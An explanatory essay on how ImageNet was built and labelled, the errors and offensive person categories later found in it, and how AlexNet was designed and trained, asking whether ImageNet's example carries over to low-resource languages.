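# Large labelled datasets, the deep-learning revival, and whether ImageNet's example transfers to low-resource languages

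## Neural networks and labelled data before 2012

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs that people have sorted into nearly 22,000 categories of object. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her group published it in 2009. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network on part of it and entered the network in the ImageNet Challenge, a yearly image-recognition contest. According to their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, with a new prologue in 2017), the network won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a year or two most computer vision research had switched to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

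The ImageNet episode suggests that a neural network can learn a task if researchers collect enough labelled examples. If so, the same approach ought to help low-resource languages, which have little digital text, recorded speech or video from which a model can learn. Whether it does depends largely on what ImageNet supplied that researchers had lacked, and on how much they had achieved without it.

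### Learning from labelled examples

Telling cats from dogs is a useful small example because researchers published figures for it before and after the deep-learning revival. In 2007 Elson, Douceur and colleagues proposed the task in *Asirra* as a way to keep automated programs off websites. Visitors had to pick out the cats from twelve photographs supplied by a pet-adoption service. People passed 99.6% of the time. The Microsoft researchers expected a computer to have at best a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing unless machine vision improved a great deal.

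A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Nobody can write a rule that uses those numbers to recognise a dog, whether it is a poodle, a chihuahua or a German shepherd running towards the camera. Supervised learning avoids the need to write one. It starts from a labelled dataset, a collection of examples each paired with the answer a model should learn to give, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns the pixel numbers into a score for each answer. Training changes the parameters until the scores agree with the labels.

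In a neural network the formula consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, bends the total through a fixed curve and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the parameters, and they start out random. For each training photograph the computer measures the loss *E*, the distance between the network's scores and the correct label. Then it works out, for every weight *w*, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little the other way:

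new *w* = old *w* − ε × ∂*E*/∂*w*

The constant ε sets the size of the step. Backpropagation finds all those slopes efficiently by computing them for the last layer, then using the chain rule of calculus to get each earlier layer's slopes from those of the layer after it. One step changes very little, so training repeats the process over thousands or millions of examples.

A program could label its training photographs correctly just by storing them with their labels, so researchers measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled examples held back from training. In *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA*, Philippe Golle (2008) trained a program on 8,000 Asirra photographs and tested it on another 2,000. It was right 82.7% of the time, enough to pass the full twelve-picture CAPTCHA about once in ten tries.

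A model that fits its training examples well and does badly on new ones has overfitted. Its parameters have settled on accidents, for instance that most of the dogs in the training set happened to be standing on grass. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, give an approximate law for the gap between the two error rates:

*E*(test) − *E*(train) ≈ *k* (*h*/*P*)^α

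Here *P* is the number of training examples, *h* is the capacity of the model, or roughly how complicated a pattern it can fit, *k* is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. Halving the gap takes twice as many examples if α is 1 and four times as many if it is 0.5. Raising the capacity lowers the training error but widens the gap, so the best size of model depends on how much data there is. By the standard reasoning, a large network trained on a small dataset would probably do badly. Even then, however, LeCun and colleagues found that networks with far more weights than would be best according to the theory still did reasonably well on new examples, and called this "somewhat of a mystery".

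### Hand-designed features and learned ones

Golle's program was built in two stages, like most image recognition of its day, and did not use a neural network. A researcher first chose which features of a picture to measure and wrote code to measure them. A general-purpose learning method then used the measurements to classify the pictures. This method was usually a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of labelled examples.

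Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, in *Cats and Dogs* (2012), show how much design by hand this took. One of their models described fur. Every six pixels it recorded the pattern of light and dark around that point, matched the pattern to the nearest of 4,000 typical ones, and counted the matches over the whole picture and over each quarter of it. A support vector machine using the resulting 20,000 numbers per photograph reached 82.6% accuracy on the team's own pet pictures. Their better model described shape. A pet's body bends too much for any template to fit, but its head does not, so they marked the heads in their pictures by hand and built a face detector for each species. Using only the scores from those two detectors, they reached 92.9% on 24,990 Asirra photographs and could have passed the twelve-picture test 42% of the time. Four years of work had raised accuracy by ten percentage points,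 and the gain came from people studying cats and dogs. LeCun and colleagues had already complained that with this method accuracy depends largely on the designer's skill at choosing features, and that the work "must be redone for each new problem".

A convolutional network learns its features from labelled examples. LeCun and colleagues built one, LeNet-5, to recognise handwritten characters. Its first layer has six filters, each a 5-by-5 grid of weights that the network applies at every position of the image to map where a small pattern occurs, such as an edge or the end of a stroke. The next layer averages each 2-by-2 block of each map, which halves the resolution, so small shifts in a stroke don't change the result much. Later filters combine the small patterns into larger ones.

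Each filter in LeNet-5 uses the same weights at every position in the image, so the first layer has 122,304 connections but only 156 parameters, and the whole network has about 60,000 parameters. Without this sharing, a network would have to learn to detect an edge separately in every part of the image, and would need examples of edges in every part. The design builds in the knowledge that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in others. In the law above, this lowers *h* without changing *P*, which helps when data is scarce.

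### Why neural networks were out of favour

Neural networks trained on labelled data worked for handwriting recognition. LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on 60,000 images of single digits and tested it on 10,000 more. It misread 0.95% of the test digits, and 0.8% after they added 540,000 distorted copies to the training set. They also built it into a cheque reader. Banks considered such a machine worth buying if it could read half of all cheques with under 1% error and pass the rest to people. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, their reader got 82% right and 1% wrong, and passed on 17%. By 1998 it was reading millions of cheques in American banks.

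The journalist Timothy Lee came away from a Princeton lecture in 2008 with the impression that neural networks had become a "backwater", as he recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (2024). The digit results partly explain why. Support vector machines had error rates between 0.8% and 1.4% on the same images, with no built-in knowledge of pictures and a tidier mathematical theory. They needed more computing per digit, but matching their accuracy was not enough to win many researchers over to neural networks. Neural networks also performed poorly when researchers tried them on larger and more complex images.

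Many also thought that training deep networks was hopeless in principle. Yoshua Bengio, one of the few who kept working on them, explains why in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016). Training reduces the loss in small steps, and it can stop at a local minimum, where every small step raises the loss even though much lower values exist elsewhere. Support vector machines do not have this problem. Bengio's group found that in a sufficiently large network most local minima are nearly as good as the best one, so the fear was largely mistaken. LeCun and colleagues had reported in 1998 that local minima rarely caused trouble in practice, but their networks were small and the report did not settle the matter. In the mid-2000s, Bengio writes, it was hard to publish on neural networks or to interest graduate students in them.

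Vision researchers also objected to neural networks because they wanted to understand how seeing works, and a network that learned everything from examples did not seem to explain anything. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group for this reason at about the time of their own success in 2012. They argue that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation" than were available in the 1980s. Their success gives them a stake in this explanation, but the 1998 results fit it. LeNet-5 made fewer errors as its training set grew from 15,000 images to 30,000 and then 60,000. In 1989, a network of its size would have taken several weeks to train and needed more data than anyone had.

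The shortage was much worse for photographs than for digits. Caltech 101, a standard dataset of the 2000s, held about 9,000 images in 101 categories. Li, Andreetto and Ranzato (2022), who made it, report in *Caltech 101* that most categories had about 50 images. The digit set had about 6,000 images per digit, over a hundred times as many, for a far easier problem. Few people minded, because hand-designed features could not have made use of much more data. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, explain that a good template has to reflect a great variety of pictures, too many for anyone to design one by hand. Collecting data also brought little prestige. Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a graduate student, told Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, that most people wondered why collecting a dataset "would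 be intellectually interesting".

### Data, computing power and algorithms

People usually attribute the change to computing power, algorithms and data. Ben Buchanan of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called these the AI triad in 2020 and summarised them for policymakers in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He added that computer scientists had long divided the subject this way.

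In an interview at the Computer History Museum, quoted by Understanding AI, Fei-Fei Li described the 2012 result as the moment when "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time": neural networks, big data in the form of ImageNet, and computing on GPUs, the graphics chips made for video games. "For the first time" is a slight overstatement, because LeCun and colleagues had already credited the progress of the 1990s to cheap fast machines, large databases and learning methods able to exploit them, and their cheque reader had all three. The difference in 2012 was mostly size. The Toronto network had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images, compared with 60,000 parameters and 60,000 images for LeNet-5.

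In the 1998 list, LeCun and colleagues wrote that large databases had become available "for problems with a large market and wide interest", a qualification missing from the later lists. That description fits handwriting on cheques but not most low-resource languages. Speakers of these languages can use the same chips and algorithms as everybody else, but recordings and texts in a language have to come from the people who use it. Whether abundant computing power and algorithms can make up for a shortage of data is therefore a much more pressing question for them than it was for image recognition.

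### Four jobs that ImageNet did

"ImageNet's example" can mean several things, because the dataset did four separate jobs.

ImageNet provided training material for the ImageNet Challenge, with roughly 1,000 photographs for each of 1,000 categories. That was about twenty times as many per category as most categories in Caltech 101 had. The equivalent for a language would be a large collection of transcribed recordings or translated sentences.

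ImageNet also provided a shared test. All entrants in the ImageNet Challenge trained on the same photographs, and the organisers scored them on different ones, so anyone could see which method was better. Caltech 101 had done the same on a small scale. A test needs far fewer labels than training does, so a language community that could never pay for a training set might still be able to build a good test.

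ImageNet's third use was to train networks that could be reused for other tasks. In 2013 and 2014 the contest site Kaggle ran a competition on telling cats from dogs. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014) gives the winning score as 98.9%, high enough to pass a twelve-picture test nearly nine times in ten. According to FastML's *Classifying images with a pre-trained deep network*, the winner, Pierre Sermanet, used OverFeat, a convolutional network that he and others at New York University had already trained on ImageNet. What the network had learned from ImageNet's thousand categories also helped it distinguish the two in the contest. By 2022, Li and Krishna write, almost every method in computer vision started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They single out medical imaging as an exception, because ImageNet contains no tumours and labelling scans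 takes scarce and expensive experts rather than crowds of online workers. A language with few trained transcribers may be in much the same position.

Finally, ImageNet supplied proof that neural networks learn from large amounts of data. Li remembers that before the 2012 contest most of her colleagues regarded the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". When Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence that October, LeCun stood up in the audience and called it an unequivocal turning point: "This is proof." Hardly anyone still doubts that neural networks can learn this way, so no language dataset can provide that proof again. But a dataset could still settle a narrower doubt, such as whether a computer can translate from a signed language at all.

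## How ImageNet was collected and labelled

Fei-Fei Li's group collected ImageNet's 14 million photographs by starting from a list of names, searching online for pictures of each, and paying people to pick out the ones that matched. Because each picture already had a proposed label, workers only had to decide whether it was right. That is largely why the group could afford ImageNet, and it also explains many of the mistakes that researchers later found in it.

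### From names to pictures

The names came from WordNet, a database of English that the Princeton psychologist George Miller started in 1985. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into one entry and gives each entry a definition and a place in a hierarchy. For example, a husky is listed under working dogs, which are under dogs and, further up, mammals. According to Schwarz, Li learned about WordNet from the linguist in the next office, Christiane Fellbaum. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2021), a critical history of the project, reports that Fellbaum also mentioned an abandoned plan to find one picture for every entry. Li wanted hundreds per entry. In *ImageNet*, the paper that announced the dataset, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) hoped to fill some 50,000 of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun entries with 50 million photographs.

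Using WordNet's entries as labels also avoided confusion between different meanings of the same word. In an earlier project, players of an online game typed labels for pictures, and a player who typed "bank" might have meant a riverside or a financial institution. WordNet has a separate entry for each meaning.

The group sent each entry's synonyms to several search engines. An engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the group ran more queries. They added words from higher up the hierarchy, searching for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using existing WordNets for those languages. After removing duplicates within each category, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures for each.

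A search result is a weak label, meaning one taken from an existing source without being checked for the purpose. Deng and colleagues put the accuracy of image search at about 10%. Li (2010), in the lecture slides *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, gives a higher average of 26% for mammals. About 80% of the candidate images for "bottlenose dolphin" were right, but only 4% of those for "walrus" and 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

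Deng and colleagues tested whether cleaning up such results was worthwhile. A simple program identified animals by a vote among the 100 most similar pictures in the collection, and it did better with the cleaned pictures than with the raw candidates. The program was crude, the images were tiny, and the result does not hold for every learning method. Denton and colleagues point out that Li herself co-wrote a 2016 paper in which models learned to classify images very well from web pictures without careful labels.

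### The voting rule

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, cleaned the collection. Each worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained the thing defined. The group told workers to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, which kept the collection varied but also meant that nobody recorded what else was in the picture.

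Some workers skipped the definition. This was a problem for entries such as "keyboard" in the sense of a rack for hanging keys, so the group added a short quiz on the definition.

One person's click was not reliable enough, and a fixed number of clicks would have wasted money on easy pictures. Most people know a cat when they see one, but few can tell a Burmese cat from a Siamese. The group therefore measured the difficulty of each category first. They took a random sample of its candidates, collected at least ten votes on each, and worked out how likely a picture was to be correct after any given run of votes. Deng and colleagues print part of the result for two categories:

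| Votes so far | Chance that it is a cat | Chance that it is a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 46% | 49% |
| 1 no | 7% | 23% |
| 2 no | 2% | 12% |

The group then kept asking workers about each remaining picture until the chance that it belonged to the category passed a preset threshold. With a 95% threshold, for example, two yes votes would be enough to accept a picture of a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. In some categories, no picture got a majority of yes votes. Deng and colleagues give "two-year-old horse" as a category that is hard to illustrate with photographs, and about a fifth of their categories ended up with very few pictures.

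To check the labels, ImageNet's creators drew 80 categories at random from the mammals and vehicles and had a separate group of people look at every picture in them. On average, 99.7% of the pictures were labelled correctly. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five errors, which is also an accuracy of 99.7%.

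### Nineteen years of looking

Before the group found Mechanical Turk, they had planned to hire Princeton undergraduates. Li's slides contain the calculation that ended this plan:

40,000 categories × 10,000 candidates × 3 people ÷ 2 pictures per second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

The 19-year estimate assumes one person working without sleep. At 2,000 working hours a year, the same 1.2 billion judgements would take that person more than 80 years. Understanding AI, drawing on Li's memoir, gives the estimate as more than 18 years. The group also considered having a program sort the pictures first, so that people would have less to do. Denton and colleagues report that the group rejected this because the labels could then be only as good as the programs of the time.

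The ImageNet group discovered Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2008. By December they had 3 million images, and by April 2010 they had 11 million and had hired more than 25,000 workers. In total they hired 49,000 workers in 167 countries. The estimated time fell from 18 or 19 years to about two, mainly because thousands of people worked at once and partly because the group settled for 21,841 categories instead of 40,000.

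Russakovsky and colleagues report a total of 14,197,122 images, an average of 650 per category. Li's budget paid for three people to look at each image, or about 42.6 million judgements. At two images a second, that is about 5,900 hours, or three years' work for one person.

This figure leaves out the rejected pictures, which workers also had to check. If every category had 10,000 candidates, there were about 218 million pictures, and checking each one three times would take 655 million judgements and 91,000 hours. The true number probably lies between the two, since the voting rule could reject an obviously unsuitable picture quickly. Even 91,000 hours averages less than two hours per worker. The total wage bill is unclear because the group never published its rates of pay.

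The contest used a smaller set. Its organisers first picked 1,000 categories at random, removed the obscure ones, and made sure that no category contained another. They later dropped some that were hard to locate in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach", and in 2012 they swapped in 90 breeds of dog. From then on the set had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking models, and 100,000 test images whose labels stayed secret.

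### Why the labels were cheap

Deng and colleagues paid nothing for photography because the pictures already existed online. They cite an estimate of more than 3 billion on the photo-sharing site Flickr alone, and search engines had indexed much of the web by subject.

The list of categories already existed too. Fellbaum and others had spent two decades on WordNet, and its hierarchy and definitions served as the instructions to workers. If Li's group had needed to define the categories and work out how to tell them apart, that alone could have taken years.

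Almost any adult could answer the labelling question in about half a second, given only a definition. This let the group recruit worldwide and replace anyone who left, but thousands of languages have fewer speakers than ImageNet had workers.

Denton and colleagues object to the assumption behind this arrangement that everybody sees the same things in a picture. They studied fifteen papers, talks and articles, most of them by ImageNet's makers. In their reading, the makers treated workers as interchangeable, settled disagreements by majority and neither named the workers nor described who they were. On one slide, Li asks, "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" She responds on the next slides with survey data on Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom earned less than $100 a week there, on top of another job. Denton and colleagues had almost nothing written by the workers themselves, so their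 history covers how the makers talked about this labour much more than how it felt to do it. Other researchers have been able to test their doubt that workers are interchangeable.

ImageNet's makers did not ask the people in the pictures, or the people who took them, for consent at any stage (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024, *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*). Asking would have meant tracing the owners of millions of photographs, which the project could hardly have done on its budget.

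### Wrong labels and missing ones

The 99.7% is the share of pictures that people judged to contain the labelled object when they were shown the label. A picture can pass this check and still have a poor label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a school bus labelled "passenger car". A worker who sees only "passenger car" may well accept it, but would choose "school bus" if shown both names.

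Beyer and colleagues used image-recognition models to propose further labels for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Where all the models agreed with the original label, they kept it. Five workers judged each of the remaining 24,889 images against up to eight labels at a time. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left the other 3,163 with no acceptable label. About 29% of the rechecked images, or roughly 15% of the whole set, had more than one valid label. Some of these showed several objects. Others fell into categories that mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook".

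Missing labels affected what models learned. Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A model that chose at random among the correct answers would match the recorded label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time. They had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tended to record, and that depended on the search query used to find the picture.

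Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for plain mistakes. They trained a model, picked out the validation images where its predictions clashed most with the label, and showed those 5,440 images to five workers each. In 2,916 cases, or about 6% of the whole set, fewer than three workers agreed that the original label was right. These cases were of several kinds:

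- 1,428 had a different label that most workers preferred.
- 597 showed both the original object and the one the model suggested.
- 293 showed neither.
- In 598 the workers could not agree.

The same method turned up only 15 errors in the 10,000 test images of handwritten digits from LeCun's group. The 6% error rate for ImageNet is a minimum, because nobody rechecked the 44,560 images that the model had not flagged.

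In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Seven trained annotators worked through related categories together, with suggestions from AI models beside each image. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images had several valid labels.

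The estimate of wrong labels thus rose from 0.3% to 6% and then 12% for the same pictures, because each later team asked a harder question or looked at more of the images, not because the earlier checks were careless. The project of Volkov and colleagues also supports what Denton and colleagues say about interchangeable eyes. Volkov's team had expected to write the guidelines only once, but had to keep revising the definitions because annotators raised cases they did not cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. In an earlier study, when an AI model and the trained annotators disagreed on difficult images, the annotators eventually accepted the model's answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues conclude that a model alone now labels better than untrained crowd workers, and that trained people working with a model do better than either, so the option Li's group had rejected as too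 inaccurate is now the best one available. However, Volkov's annotators were all European and few had expert knowledge of animals, so their labels are unlikely to be final.

The "any adult" condition breaks down for wild animals. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a study in which researchers and ecologists examined 13,450 validation images, mostly of wild species, and found 12% mislabelled, and more than 90% in some categories. Volkov and colleagues corrected the label on a photograph of a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper". It was a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost identical, which they confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Asking more untrained people to label such a picture does not help much, because most will make the same mistake.

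Errors on this scale evidently did not stop networks from learning, since the Toronto network trained on labels collected in the same way. They matter more in a test set, where a wrong label causes a model's correct answer to be counted as a mistake. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the errors did not change the ranking of models, but that some models would have swapped places if the share of mislabelled images had been modestly higher.

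### The categories for people

Li's group also collected pictures for WordNet's nouns for kinds of people. The full dataset had 2,832 of these categories, with about 1.2 million pictures. In 2009 the group removed the entries that WordNet marked as offensive or as slurs, but WordNet had not marked every offensive term. Many other categories described people in ways that a photograph cannot show.

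The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen brought this to wide attention in September 2019. Their *Excavating AI* describes examples including a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser", a woman asleep on an aeroplane labelled "snob" and a young woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac". They also trained a model on these categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph of themselves and see how the model labelled them.

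Enough workers voted yes for each of these pictures to be accepted, even though no worker could know, for example, whether a stranger on a beach steals things. The voting rule measures agreement, and workers can agree because they share a stereotype.

The pictures of people had already gone offline in January 2019. Five days after Roulette appeared, ImageNet's makers announced that they would permanently remove about half of them. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami, Li, Deng and Russakovsky, 2019) explains why. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 category names as offensive or sensitive, and these categories held 600,040 images. Yang and colleagues judged that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories could be recognised from a picture. They blamed these problems on WordNet's ageing vocabulary and the ambition to illustrate every entry in it. The official 2021 release keeps only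 those 158 categories of people and has 13,153,500 images in 19,167 categories overall.

Yang and colleagues treat the problem as a fault in particular categories that careful filtering can correct, while Crawford and Paglen hold that no filter can correct it, because sorting people into types by their looks is a political act whichever words one uses. Luccioni and Crawford examined the 2021 release and found evidence for the second view. The surviving categories include "friend" and "stranger", which describe a relation between two people and not anyone's appearance. All the pictures under "rapper" were of Black men. More than 25,000 images from the deleted categories remained under other labels; a picture once labelled "lover", for example, was now labelled "bosom". The critics seem to be right about categories of people, but their argument is weaker for categories such as walruses, where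 an expert can check whether a label is correct.

None of this had much to do with the 2012 result, because the contest's 1,000 categories included only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. The correction also came late, and few models used it. Luccioni and Crawford surveyed 65 widely shared image models, and of the 20 that appeared after the cleaned release, only one was trained on it.

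The lack of consent affects the contest images too. ImageNet's makers later found faces in 17% of them, 562,626 in all, and published a version with the faces blurred. Models lost very little accuracy on it, since a network can recognise a bicycle without seeing the rider's face. Blurring would damage a collection of sign-language videos far more, because signers use their faces for part of the grammar.

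## How AlexNet learned from ImageNet

Researchers now call the Toronto network AlexNet, after Krizhevsky. It had the same basic design as LeNet-5 but a thousand times as many parameters. A network that large takes a long time to train and tends to memorise its training examples. Most of AlexNet's new features addressed one of these two problems.

In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, the historian Hsu (2025) traces the project to 2011. Sutskever, a graduate student of Hinton's, believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and ImageNet was a chance to test the idea. He persuaded a fellow student, Krizhevsky, to try it. Krizhevsky had already written a program that trained convolutional networks on graphics chips, using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. He extended the program and ran it on a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards in his bedroom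 at his parents' house. Then he spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network.

### One photograph through the network

ImageNet's photographs vary in size, so AlexNet's team resized each one until its shorter side was 256 pixels and cut out the central square. They then subtracted from every pixel its average value over the training set. During training, the program picked a random patch of 224 by 224 pixels from the square. Each pixel had one number each for red, green and blue, so the network's input was 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

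The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. Each filter moves across the patch four pixels at a time and produces a high number wherever the pixels match its pattern. This gives 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers. The network replaces every negative number with zero, then shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each 3-by-3 block. Four more convolutional layers follow, each applying its filters to the maps from the layer before. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning every unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer. The final layer has 1,000 units, one for each category.

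The layer sizes come from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and the parameter counts follow from them:

| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters, 11 × 11 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 35,000 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters, 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 885,000 |
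| 4, convolutional | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters, 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 443,000 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37.8 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4.1 million |

AlexNet's five convolutional layers hold less than 4% of its roughly 61 million parameters, because each filter reuses its weights at every position. The first fully connected layer holds more than 60%.

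After training, the filters in AlexNet's first layer respond to edges at various angles and to blobs of colour. To study the later layers, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a close copy of AlexNet and traced its strongest responses back to the pixels that caused them. The second layer responded to corners and to edges between colours, and the third to textures such as mesh and printed text. Some filters in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs. The fifth layer responded to whole objects, such as keyboards, or dogs in many poses. The ImageNet labels used for training gave only the category of each picture, not the location of any faces. In the same year as AlexNet, Parkhi's team still had to mark the heads of their cats and dogs by hand.

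Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". They printed only a few examples, but in each one the network relied on the objects in the picture, not just the background.

To get probabilities from the last layer's 1,000 scores, the network applies a formula called softmax. If *z* is the score for a category, then

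probability of the category = e^*z* ÷ (sum of e^*z* over all 1,000 categories)

This makes every result positive and makes them add up to 1.

### Changing the weights

The loss for the photograph is *E* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct label. An untrained network gives each category a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so its loss is about 6.9. A network that gave the correct label, "Pomeranian", a probability of 90% would have a loss of about 0.1. Since the probabilities add up to 1, raising the correct one lowers the total of the others.

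Backpropagation then finds the slope of the loss for every weight. The team averaged the slopes over 128 photographs at a time and updated each weight *w* as follows:

new *v* = 0.9 × old *v* − 0.0005 × ε × *w* − ε × (average slope)

new *w* = *w* + new *v*

Here *v* is the size of the step. The first term, momentum, keeps 90% of the previous step, so a weight changes faster when successive batches push it the same way. The second term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Researchers normally use it to limit overfitting, but the Toronto team found that it also lowered the error on the training photographs. They started with ε at 0.01 and divided it by ten each time the error on the validation photographs stopped falling, three times in all.

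The team trained AlexNet for about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs. Each pass took about 9,400 updates to the network's weights, or some 840,000 in all. In Zeiler and Fergus's copy of the network, the lower layers settled within a few passes, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50.

### What each part of the design added

The ImageNet Challenge's main score was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. Top-1 error is stricter and counts only the first guess. The Toronto team ran most of its experiments on the photographs from the 2010 contest, because that was the only year whose test labels were public.

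Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton considered the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the most important of AlexNet's new features. In LeNet-5, each unit passed the weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve that levels off at about 1.7 and −1.7. On the flat parts of the curve the slope is almost zero, so backpropagation passes back very little and the weights hardly change. A ReLU outputs max(0, *x*), which is the sum *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 for every positive sum.

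The team tested this on a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 images. With ReLUs, the network reached 25% training error six times faster than with an S-shaped curve. The test measured training speed, not accuracy, on a much smaller network than AlexNet. The team found that the speedup varied with the network's design but was always several-fold. AlexNet took five to six days to train. If it had also been six times slower without ReLUs, each run would have taken a month or more, and Krizhevsky could have made about a dozen runs in his year of adjustments.

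The team used a second graphics card because a GTX 580 had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the network they wanted. They put half of the filters on each card. The cards exchanged data only at the third layer and in the fully connected layers, so filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers took input from only half of the previous layer's maps. The two-card network had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower than a one-card network with half as many filters in most layers. The team thought this understated the gain, because the one-card network had nearly as many parameters in total. The split also led the first-layer filters to specialise. In every run, those on one card became colour-specific, while those on the other were largely insensitive to colour.

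AlexNet's second GPU was probably less essential than the team believed. Zeiler and Fergus trained their version of the network on a single GTX 580 in 12 days, even with the connections that AlexNet had left out.

Two smaller changes also lowered top-5 error. Response normalisation, which reduces a unit's output when neighbouring filters are also active at the same spot, lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. Overlapping the 3-by-3 blocks used to shrink the feature maps lowered it by 0.3 points.

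AlexNet's accuracy depended on its depth. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised top-1 error by about 2 percentage points, even though each of these layers holds only around 1% of the parameters.

### More parameters than the labels could settle

Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits of information, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. The 1.2 million labels therefore supplied about 12 million bits for AlexNet's 60 million parameters, or a fifth of a bit per parameter. The earlier LeNet-5 had 60,000 parameters and 60,000 digit labels of 3.3 bits each, or more than three bits per parameter. Because AlexNet had so little information per parameter, many settings of its weights would fit the training photographs, and most of them would do badly on new ones.

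One way the team reduced overfitting was to make more training examples from the photographs it had. A 224-pixel patch can sit in about 32 × 32 positions inside a 256-pixel square, and each patch can also be mirrored, which gives 2,048 versions of every photograph. Small shifts and mirroring don't change what a photograph shows, so the label stays correct. The computer's main processor made the patches while the graphics cards worked on the previous batch, so the extra examples added no training time. They help far less than 2,048 new photographs would, because they are nearly identical. The team gave no error rate for training without the extra examples, but reported that overfitting would have forced it to use a much smaller network. Randomly changing the colour and brightness of the light also lowered top-1 error by about one percentage point.

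The team also tested the network on patches, averaging its predictions for the four corners, the centre and the mirror images of all five, which cut top-5 error from 18.3% to 17.0%.

The other remedy was dropout. For each training photograph, the program set each unit's output in the first two fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half. A unit couldn't rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes, because they might be missing, so it had to learn something useful by itself. In testing, all the units were active and the program halved their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of updates training needed.

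The AlexNet paper gives no figure for the gain from dropout, but the same group had published one a few months earlier. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) trained an earlier, smaller version of the network on the 2010 photographs. Its top-1 error was 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. The version without dropout lacked the two large fully connected layers, which overfitted so badly that the network did better without them. The 6.2-point gain therefore comes from dropout together with the layers it made usable.

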